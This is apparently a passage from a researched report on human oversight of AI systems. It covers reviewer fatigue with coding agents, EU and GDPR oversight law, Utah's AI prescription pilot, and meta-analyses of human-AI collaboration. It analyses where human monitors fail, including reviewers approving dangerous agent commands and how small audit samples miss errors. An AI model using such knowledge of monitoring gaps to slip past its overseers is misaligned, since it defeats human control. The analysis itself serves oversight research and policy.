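One objection to the paper is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can make a bad action look reasonable.

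Companies can measure their own reviewers without settling these arguments in general. They can watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plant a known error in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment was a test of the second kind. A company that ran one on its engineers' real projects, with a command that couldn't do any harm, would learn how they behave when the code is theirs. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who expect this may refuse harmless commands to be safe, which would make the agents wait even longer.

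## Laws that require human oversight

A company can decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval, but when AI helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment, the law may require a person to take part. The main European rule lists what that person must be able to do, but sets no standard for how many of the system's mistakes they must catch. Critics argue that such rules make flawed systems look safe. In Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions, doctors instead check every prescription at first and fewer as evidence about the AI accumulates.

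### What Article 14 demands

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the developer, must supply a system that enables the overseers to:

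- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has its own duty under Article 26(2) to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

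No item on this list requires a person to approve each decision. A system that acts by default while someone watches could meet them all, so Article 14 allows what Baum and Laux call a human *on* the loop. The rule is stricter for AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 9% will get past both. If the same resemblances fool both people, 30% still will.

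The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on judging a chatbot's answers critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also point to an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time the overseer has for each case.

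These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that postponed them came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

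### When a score settles the decision

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for instance when the automated decision is necessary for a contract.

A bank could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by paying an employee to click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it. Regulators have tried to prevent this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes the British data protection authority's view that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it.

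The EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023)). SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided independently whether to grant a loan. The court disagreed, ruling that the score itself is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the National Law Review explains. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this factual finding.

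The court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic, but a lender that knows only the score can't explain how SCHUFA calculated it. According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the ruling puts the duties of Article 22 on the agency as well as the lender. The ruling left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

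How often people agree with a score is an imperfect measure of how strongly they draw on it. A careful loan officer who ignores an accurate score will still agree with it most of the time. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the risk score almost as often without seeing it as after seeing it, so seeing the score explains only a small part of the agreement. A regulator could make the same comparison at a bank by hiding the score from loan officers for a random sample of applications.

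Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This test could make decisions worse. Suppose an AI is right in 97 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overrules it in ten to show independence. Even if those ten include all three of the AI's mistakes, the other seven reversals turn right answers into wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 93%.

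The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that, by March 2026, member states' governments were discussing a compromise draft that seemed to have dropped the change.

### Overseers who can't oversee

Green examined 41 laws, bills and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Much like Article 14, those seven generally say that overseers should be able to override the system, understand it and avoid depending on it.

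Green argues that the evidence is against all three hopes:

- People who can override an algorithm usually do so in the wrong cases.
- Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.
- Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were.

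If Green is right, an oversight rule can do more harm than no rule. An agency that would not let a questionable algorithm decide alone may adopt it because an official will check each case. If the official can't spot the errors, the public gets the algorithm's mistakes and a false sense of security. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then someone has to show that judges can tell when to follow it.

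Better overseers would answer only part of the objection. Someone who thinks police facial recognition is unjust because it expands surveillance would still think so if officers caught every false match. Green adds that effective oversight could make such a system harder to oppose.

Green therefore wants agencies to provide evidence before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, then ask how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

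| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

Where the table lists "mostly or only people", the algorithm may play a part only if rigorous research shows that it improves people's decisions. Developers would run experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would also need to approve the agency's written case. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

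This proposal puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and lets unaided officials continue without passing any test, which could do harm if they decide badly. In the New York bail simulation, using an algorithm could have kept far more people out of jail with no increase in crime, and each year of testing would have delayed that gain. Green replies that agencies that reject an algorithm can still reform in other ways.

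Some of Green's evidence also weakens the claim that oversight fails. Green cites a study of child-welfare workers who successfully overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed their risk score. These exceptions strengthen the case for testing oversight, because nobody could have identified the successful overseers without outcome data.

### Appeals, unusual cases and blame

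Defenders of oversight can accept that people don't raise average accuracy and still want them involved, partly because a person can hear appeals. Suppose a welfare agency's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. An official who reviews every refusal finds a mistake in one case out of 20, and may soon stop looking. If the official reviews only appeals, and 100 people appeal, including 30 of the 50 who were wrongly refused, almost a third of the cases are mistakes. The applicants can also supply facts that the software lacked.

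The other 20 people get no help. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that people who do appeal may suffer while they wait. Appeals are therefore a good use of scarce human attention, but the system still needs to make few mistakes in the first place.

People may also catch unusual cases in which an error would be disastrous. Suppose an official reviews 10,000 benefit decisions, prevents five wrongful refusals that would have left families homeless, and introduces 20 errors of a few euros each. Accuracy falls slightly, but the official has done far more good than harm. Similarly, a count of missed court dates leaves out some of the reasons judges have for departing from a risk score. Green cites Binns's argument that justice for individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, but also Huq's doubts about a general right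 to a human decision. The case for the official depends on whether they notice the five families among 10,000 files, which an agency can test.

A named person can also answer for a decision, which software can't do. But that person may not be the one who could have prevented the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, this person shields those who built the system or chose to use it from blame.

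Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the police officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the detective could and should have investigated further. The objection is that disciplining the detective did not address the decision to use the system.

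The person making the decision can also avoid blame. In Kentucky, an official recommendation seemed to protect judges who followed it from criticism. A law that only requires a person in the process doesn't determine whether that person will be blamed or protected. Liability rules can do more by making whoever controls the system's design and use pay for its failures.

### A name on every prescription, a check on one in ten

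Utah's pilot with Nolla Health relies less on constant vigilance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the pilot's three stages begin with physicians approving every prescription and end with a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples.

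The software can prescribe only certain creams and gels for acne. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne, so some unusual cases reach a doctor without anyone having to spot them. A severe adverse event pauses automatic prescriptions and restores full physician review.

Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, just above the 95% it needs to move to the next stage. But if they see the AI's choice before making their own, some of that agreement may be over-reliance. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so approval alone is weak evidence that a decision was right. A better test would be to have physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice.

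The third stage raises the question of what a 10% sample can detect. If a share *e* of prescriptions are wrong and a physician reviews *n* of them at random,

chance that the sample contains at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, the physician reviews 100 of them. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the one-year pilot for the third.

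| Prescriptions that are wrong | Wrong prescriptions per month | Chance that one month's sample contains any | Chance over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 59% |

A monthly sample of 100 will therefore reliably reveal a problem only if at least about 3% of prescriptions are wrong. At that rate, about 27 of the month's 30 mistakes would be among the prescriptions nobody reviewed. If the physician recognises only half of the mistakes, the error rate would have to reach about 6% before the sample reliably revealed a problem.

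The number of prescriptions in the sample matters more than the percentage sampled. If Nolla issued only 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 20, and reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding a mistake only if the error rate were at least about 14%. The second stage is more informative because a physician reviews every case. If physicians reviewed 500 prescriptions and correctly found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.6%.

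In addition to the random samples, a physician reviews every reported side effect. This works for a rash, which a patient will notice, but works less well for a skin condition that the AI has mistaken for acne. Utah can reasonably accept a few undetected mistakes with a mild cream, but the same sample would be much too small for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand if the AI chose it wrongly. The state's policy is to require more evidence as the possible harm increases.

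Doctors have questioned the state's supervision of its pilots. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the earlier Doctronic programme for prescription renewals, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Utah can relax only its own rules, so federal law still applies to the pilots. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needs federal review.

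Every prescription is issued under a supervising physician's licence. In the third stage, up to nine in ten prescriptions will therefore carry the name of a doctor who may never have looked at them, which could make that doctor a moral crumple zone. Utah has partly guarded against this by keeping the company liable too. Nolla must carry insurance that covers harm from the AI or self-insure, and its agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce bars it from disclaiming liability for such harm in its terms of use.

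## What pooled experiments show about combining people and AI

Utah's pilot tests one arrangement for one skin condition, but a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, can show whether combining people and AI usually helps. Two meta-analyses by the same research team found that people do better with an AI than without it, but that the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments in the first meta-analysis were short and gave participants no feedback, so practised users may get different results.

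### Two averages that are easy to confuse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples,

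*g* = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. Suppose people score 74% with an AI and 70% without it, and the standard deviation is 8 points. Then *g* is 4/8, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| The pair compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
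|---|---|---|
| The person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The first and third rows can both be true because the person does better alone in some experiments and the AI does better alone in others. Suppose the person scores 80 and the AI 60 in one experiment, the scores are reversed in another, and the pair scores 75 both times. The person and the AI each average 70, so the pair beats both averages, but in each experiment it scores five points below whichever did better alone. It is therefore wrong to summarise the result as "people and AI do worse together than either does alone".

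Results also varied a lot around the averages. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and AI together did better than either alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues use two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) to explain when human-AI pairs gain and lose. Participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests in one task and identified birds in photographs in the other.

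| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The other experiments followed the same pattern. The average synergy was 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Malone suggested in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

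That may be true, but the pattern could also arise if people are slow to change their minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people switch to the AI's answer in 40% of cases where only the AI is right and in 10% of cases where only they are right.

| Out of 100 cases | Person is better | AI is better |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 20 |
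| Person alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 70 | 80 |
| Person with AI | 82 | 77 |

People in the two columns are equally good at telling when to switch, but only those in the first achieve synergy. If this explanation is right, a company could turn a gain into a loss by upgrading its AI, even if its staff used the new one exactly as they had used the old one.

The company might not notice, because the AI's help would seem more valuable than before. In the table, the AI adds two correct answers in the first column and seven in the second. The pooled experiments show the same pattern, with an average augmentation of 0.40 when the person was better than the AI and 0.74 when the AI was better.

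The two examples are less typical than they look. Cabrera and colleagues chose the AI's answers so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary items right but only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. They told participants that it was 90% accurate. Some participants saw only the AI's answers. Others also saw a warning on the difficult items, for example that the AI was 20% accurate on that type. The 69% and 90% scores match the gains reported for the people who saw warnings, so they appear to come from that group. People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people without AI on either task.

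The warnings worked well for birds. People could distinguish two kinds of woodpecker on their own, did worse when they saw only the AI's answer, and did better again with a warning. For reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve answers on the difficult items. But there were only two possible answers and the AI was right on just 20% of these items, so reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary items and reversed its answer whenever a warning appeared would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%.

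A third task, labelling satellite images, is an exception to the general pattern. People scored about 90% alone, compared with the AI's 73%, but did not improve significantly with its help.

### Deciding and creating

Average synergy was −0.27 in tasks where people chose between options or gave a number, and 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, but the average for creation tasks is not significantly different from zero (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48) and comes from only 34 of the 370 results.

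Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a human idea with routine material that an AI can fill in. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the AI was usually weaker than the person at creative tasks and stronger at decisions. In creative tasks, the pair beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52. The contrast may therefore reflect how well AI wrote before mid-2023 more than anything special about creative work. In Merali's later experiment, strong models working alone wrote better reports than people who used them.

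Vaccaro and colleagues were more hopeful about giving the person and the AI different parts of a task, but only three experiments had tried this. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment, so the therapists could contribute what they knew without having to decide when to overrule it. The AI was right 93% of the time with their feedback and 87% without it, while the therapists alone were right 75% of the time.

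### Explanations, first answers and evidence

Showing people an AI's reasons or its confidence, which many designers hoped would help them spot its mistakes, did not significantly change synergy on average. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with displayed confidence and −0.29 without it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's explanation. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly in 75% of the meals. In one design, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to click to see the AI's answer, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

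| Correct choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | Three designs that encourage thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Results did not differ significantly between the designs, so they don't show that answering first works better than the other two. A trial with physicians also found no clear difference between answering before and after seeing the AI's advice.

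Overall accuracy stayed about the same because people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people chose correctly in about 72% of meals with a plain explanation and 67% with the other designs. The other designs therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. If the same gain and loss held for other AIs, these designs would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time (5/24). This rough estimate suggests that making people commit to an answer first is a poor way to raise average accuracy with a very accurate AI. It could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

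Another approach is to give people evidence without a recommendation. For the antibiotic decision, software might show which facts in the patient's record point towards an infection and which point away from it, and leave the conclusion to the doctor. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that evidence for and against each possible answer made people more accurate than either a recommendation or an explanation alone, though they under-relied on the AI slightly more than when it gave a recommendation. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the same idea and found no improvement over other kinds of AI support or over no AI.

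Evidence may help most when a case is hard. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, point out that recommendations may be least useful in straightforward cases, where AI is most accurate but experts already know what to do. They asked 25 physicians to think aloud about complex sepsis cases while using eight kinds of AI information, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. The physicians valued information that was relevant to their decision and added to what they knew. This finding is useful for designers, but it isn't evidence that patients would do better.

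### Advice and conversation

Most of the AIs in the first meta-analysis gave an answer that people could only accept or reject, whereas people can ask a chatbot questions and challenge its replies. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also scored about 16 points higher with a small Llama model that got only 39% right alone.

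GPT-4o was better than people at this decision task, so we would expect a loss based on the pooled results. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way AI advice with explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. But people using the chatbots improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone.

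Conversation could therefore explain some of the difference, but the two experiments also used different questions and different AIs. A follow-up question also gives the model another attempt, and having the AI check its own work might provide some of that benefit without a person. Conversation does not guarantee synergy, either. The physicians in Goh's trial could question GPT-4 as much as they liked and still scored far below it.

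Some people were much better at working with the chatbots than others, and this ability correlated only moderately (0.34) with skill at answering the questions alone. People whose messages took account of what information the AI had got better answers from it. An employer who picks AI users by how well they work alone may therefore miss some of the best ones.

### Would practised users do better?

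*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reanalyzes all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and gave participants no feedback on which answers were right. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI fails.

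Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

| Conditions | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true values. Explanations may help once people can check them against the right answers, which would explain why they made no difference on average. But both estimates with feedback are compatible with no synergy, and the one with explanations is based on 24 results. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so the tasks that come with feedback may be ones where human and AI judgements are easier to combine.

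The hotel-review experiment is another hint that a short test can understate what people achieve. Participants who saw warnings improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. If they improved steadily, they finished at about 78%, above the AI's 73%, although they averaged 69%. The group had only about 25 people, and Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

Practice can also make results worse, as people stop checking the AI or start ignoring its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi separate the two stages:

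long-run effect = effect on first use + effect of getting used to the AI.

Suppose an AI makes doctors 6 points more accurate on the first day, but after a year they check it less carefully and lose 4 of those points. A one-day experiment would measure a gain of 6 points, although the long-run gain is only 2. If the AI instead adds 2 points at first and doctors gain another 4 as they learn its weaknesses, the same experiment would measure only 2 of the eventual 6 points.

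A longer trial does not solve this if it switches the AI on and off between cases for the same person. Someone who has become careless with the AI may also do worse on the cases without it, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is. The Dane County bail trial had this kind of design. The researchers found no effects carrying over between cases, but their test may have been too weak to detect them.

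People in many jobs also get much less feedback than an experiment can provide. The reanalysis is therefore most encouraging for jobs such as customer support, where an agent soon sees whether a suggested reply worked.

### Limits of the averages

The models in the 2024 meta-analysis are now very old. In an October 2026 update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but only 171 results came with a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Still, newer AI does not seem to have produced synergy on average, and if people are slow to defer to a better AI, further progress could make synergy more negative.

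Researchers also chose tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone, since the comparison requires both scores. This leaves out work that neither can do without the other. Most experiments also required an answer, although a doctor in doubt can order another test. Experiments that don't allow "I don't know" miss the harm found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong were much less willing to withhold an answer, even when accurate answers earned them money.

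Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how often rare, disastrous mistakes occur. A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* raised this objection, and Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that people who prevent such mistakes may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Finally, the better party is a demanding benchmark because researchers identify it after seeing the results, while an organisation has to choose in advance. In the earlier example, where one party scores 80, the other 60 and the pair 75, an organisation using one party alone would need to pick the better one at least three quarters of the time to match the pair. The benchmark is fairer where the organisation can first test both on its own cases.

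### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases from medicine, courts and office work by the features that seem to matter most. "Not compared" means the study did not test the AI alone.

| Case | More accurate | Private information | When the AI's output arrived | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug and kidney alerts | Not compared | Clinician: facts missing from the record | When ordering a drug or opening the chart | Care given, patients' health |
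| Kenyan clinics | Not compared | Clinician: the examination and unrecorded facts | During the visit | Quality of notes, treatment failure |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | AI | None: both had the written case | When the physician asked | Written reasoning |
| Chest X-rays | AI, compared with 78% of radiologists | Radiologist, if shown the patient's history | With the image | Agreement with specialists |
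| German breast screening | Not compared | Not measured | "Normal" tag before reading, alert after it | Cancers found, recalls |
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | Score, compared with 90% of judges who saw it | Judge: facts outside the records | Before the decision | Missed court dates, new arrests |
| Bail in Dane County | Judge, if unnecessary cash bail counts heavily | Judge: possibly from the hearing | At the first hearing | Misconduct, unnecessary cash bail |
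| Fact-checking | AI, slightly | Person: web searches | With each statement | Correct answers |
| Customer support | Not compared | Little: the tool followed the chat | During the chat | Problems solved per hour |
| Professional reports | AI, if a strong model | Almost none: fictional companies | When the worker asked | Experts' grades |
| Coding agents' commands | Automated check | None: not the testers' own project | Before each command | Dangerous commands stopped |
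| Acne prescriptions in Utah | Not yet known | Not reported | Before approval at first, later often with no review | Agreement with physicians, side effects |

Most of the studies of real patients and customers did not test the AI alone. Researchers can easily test it alone on a written case or an image, but these formats leave out much of what a person might know and the AI doesn't. The pooled synergy figure can only use studies that scored the AI alone, so it may underestimate what people add when they can examine a patient or question a client.
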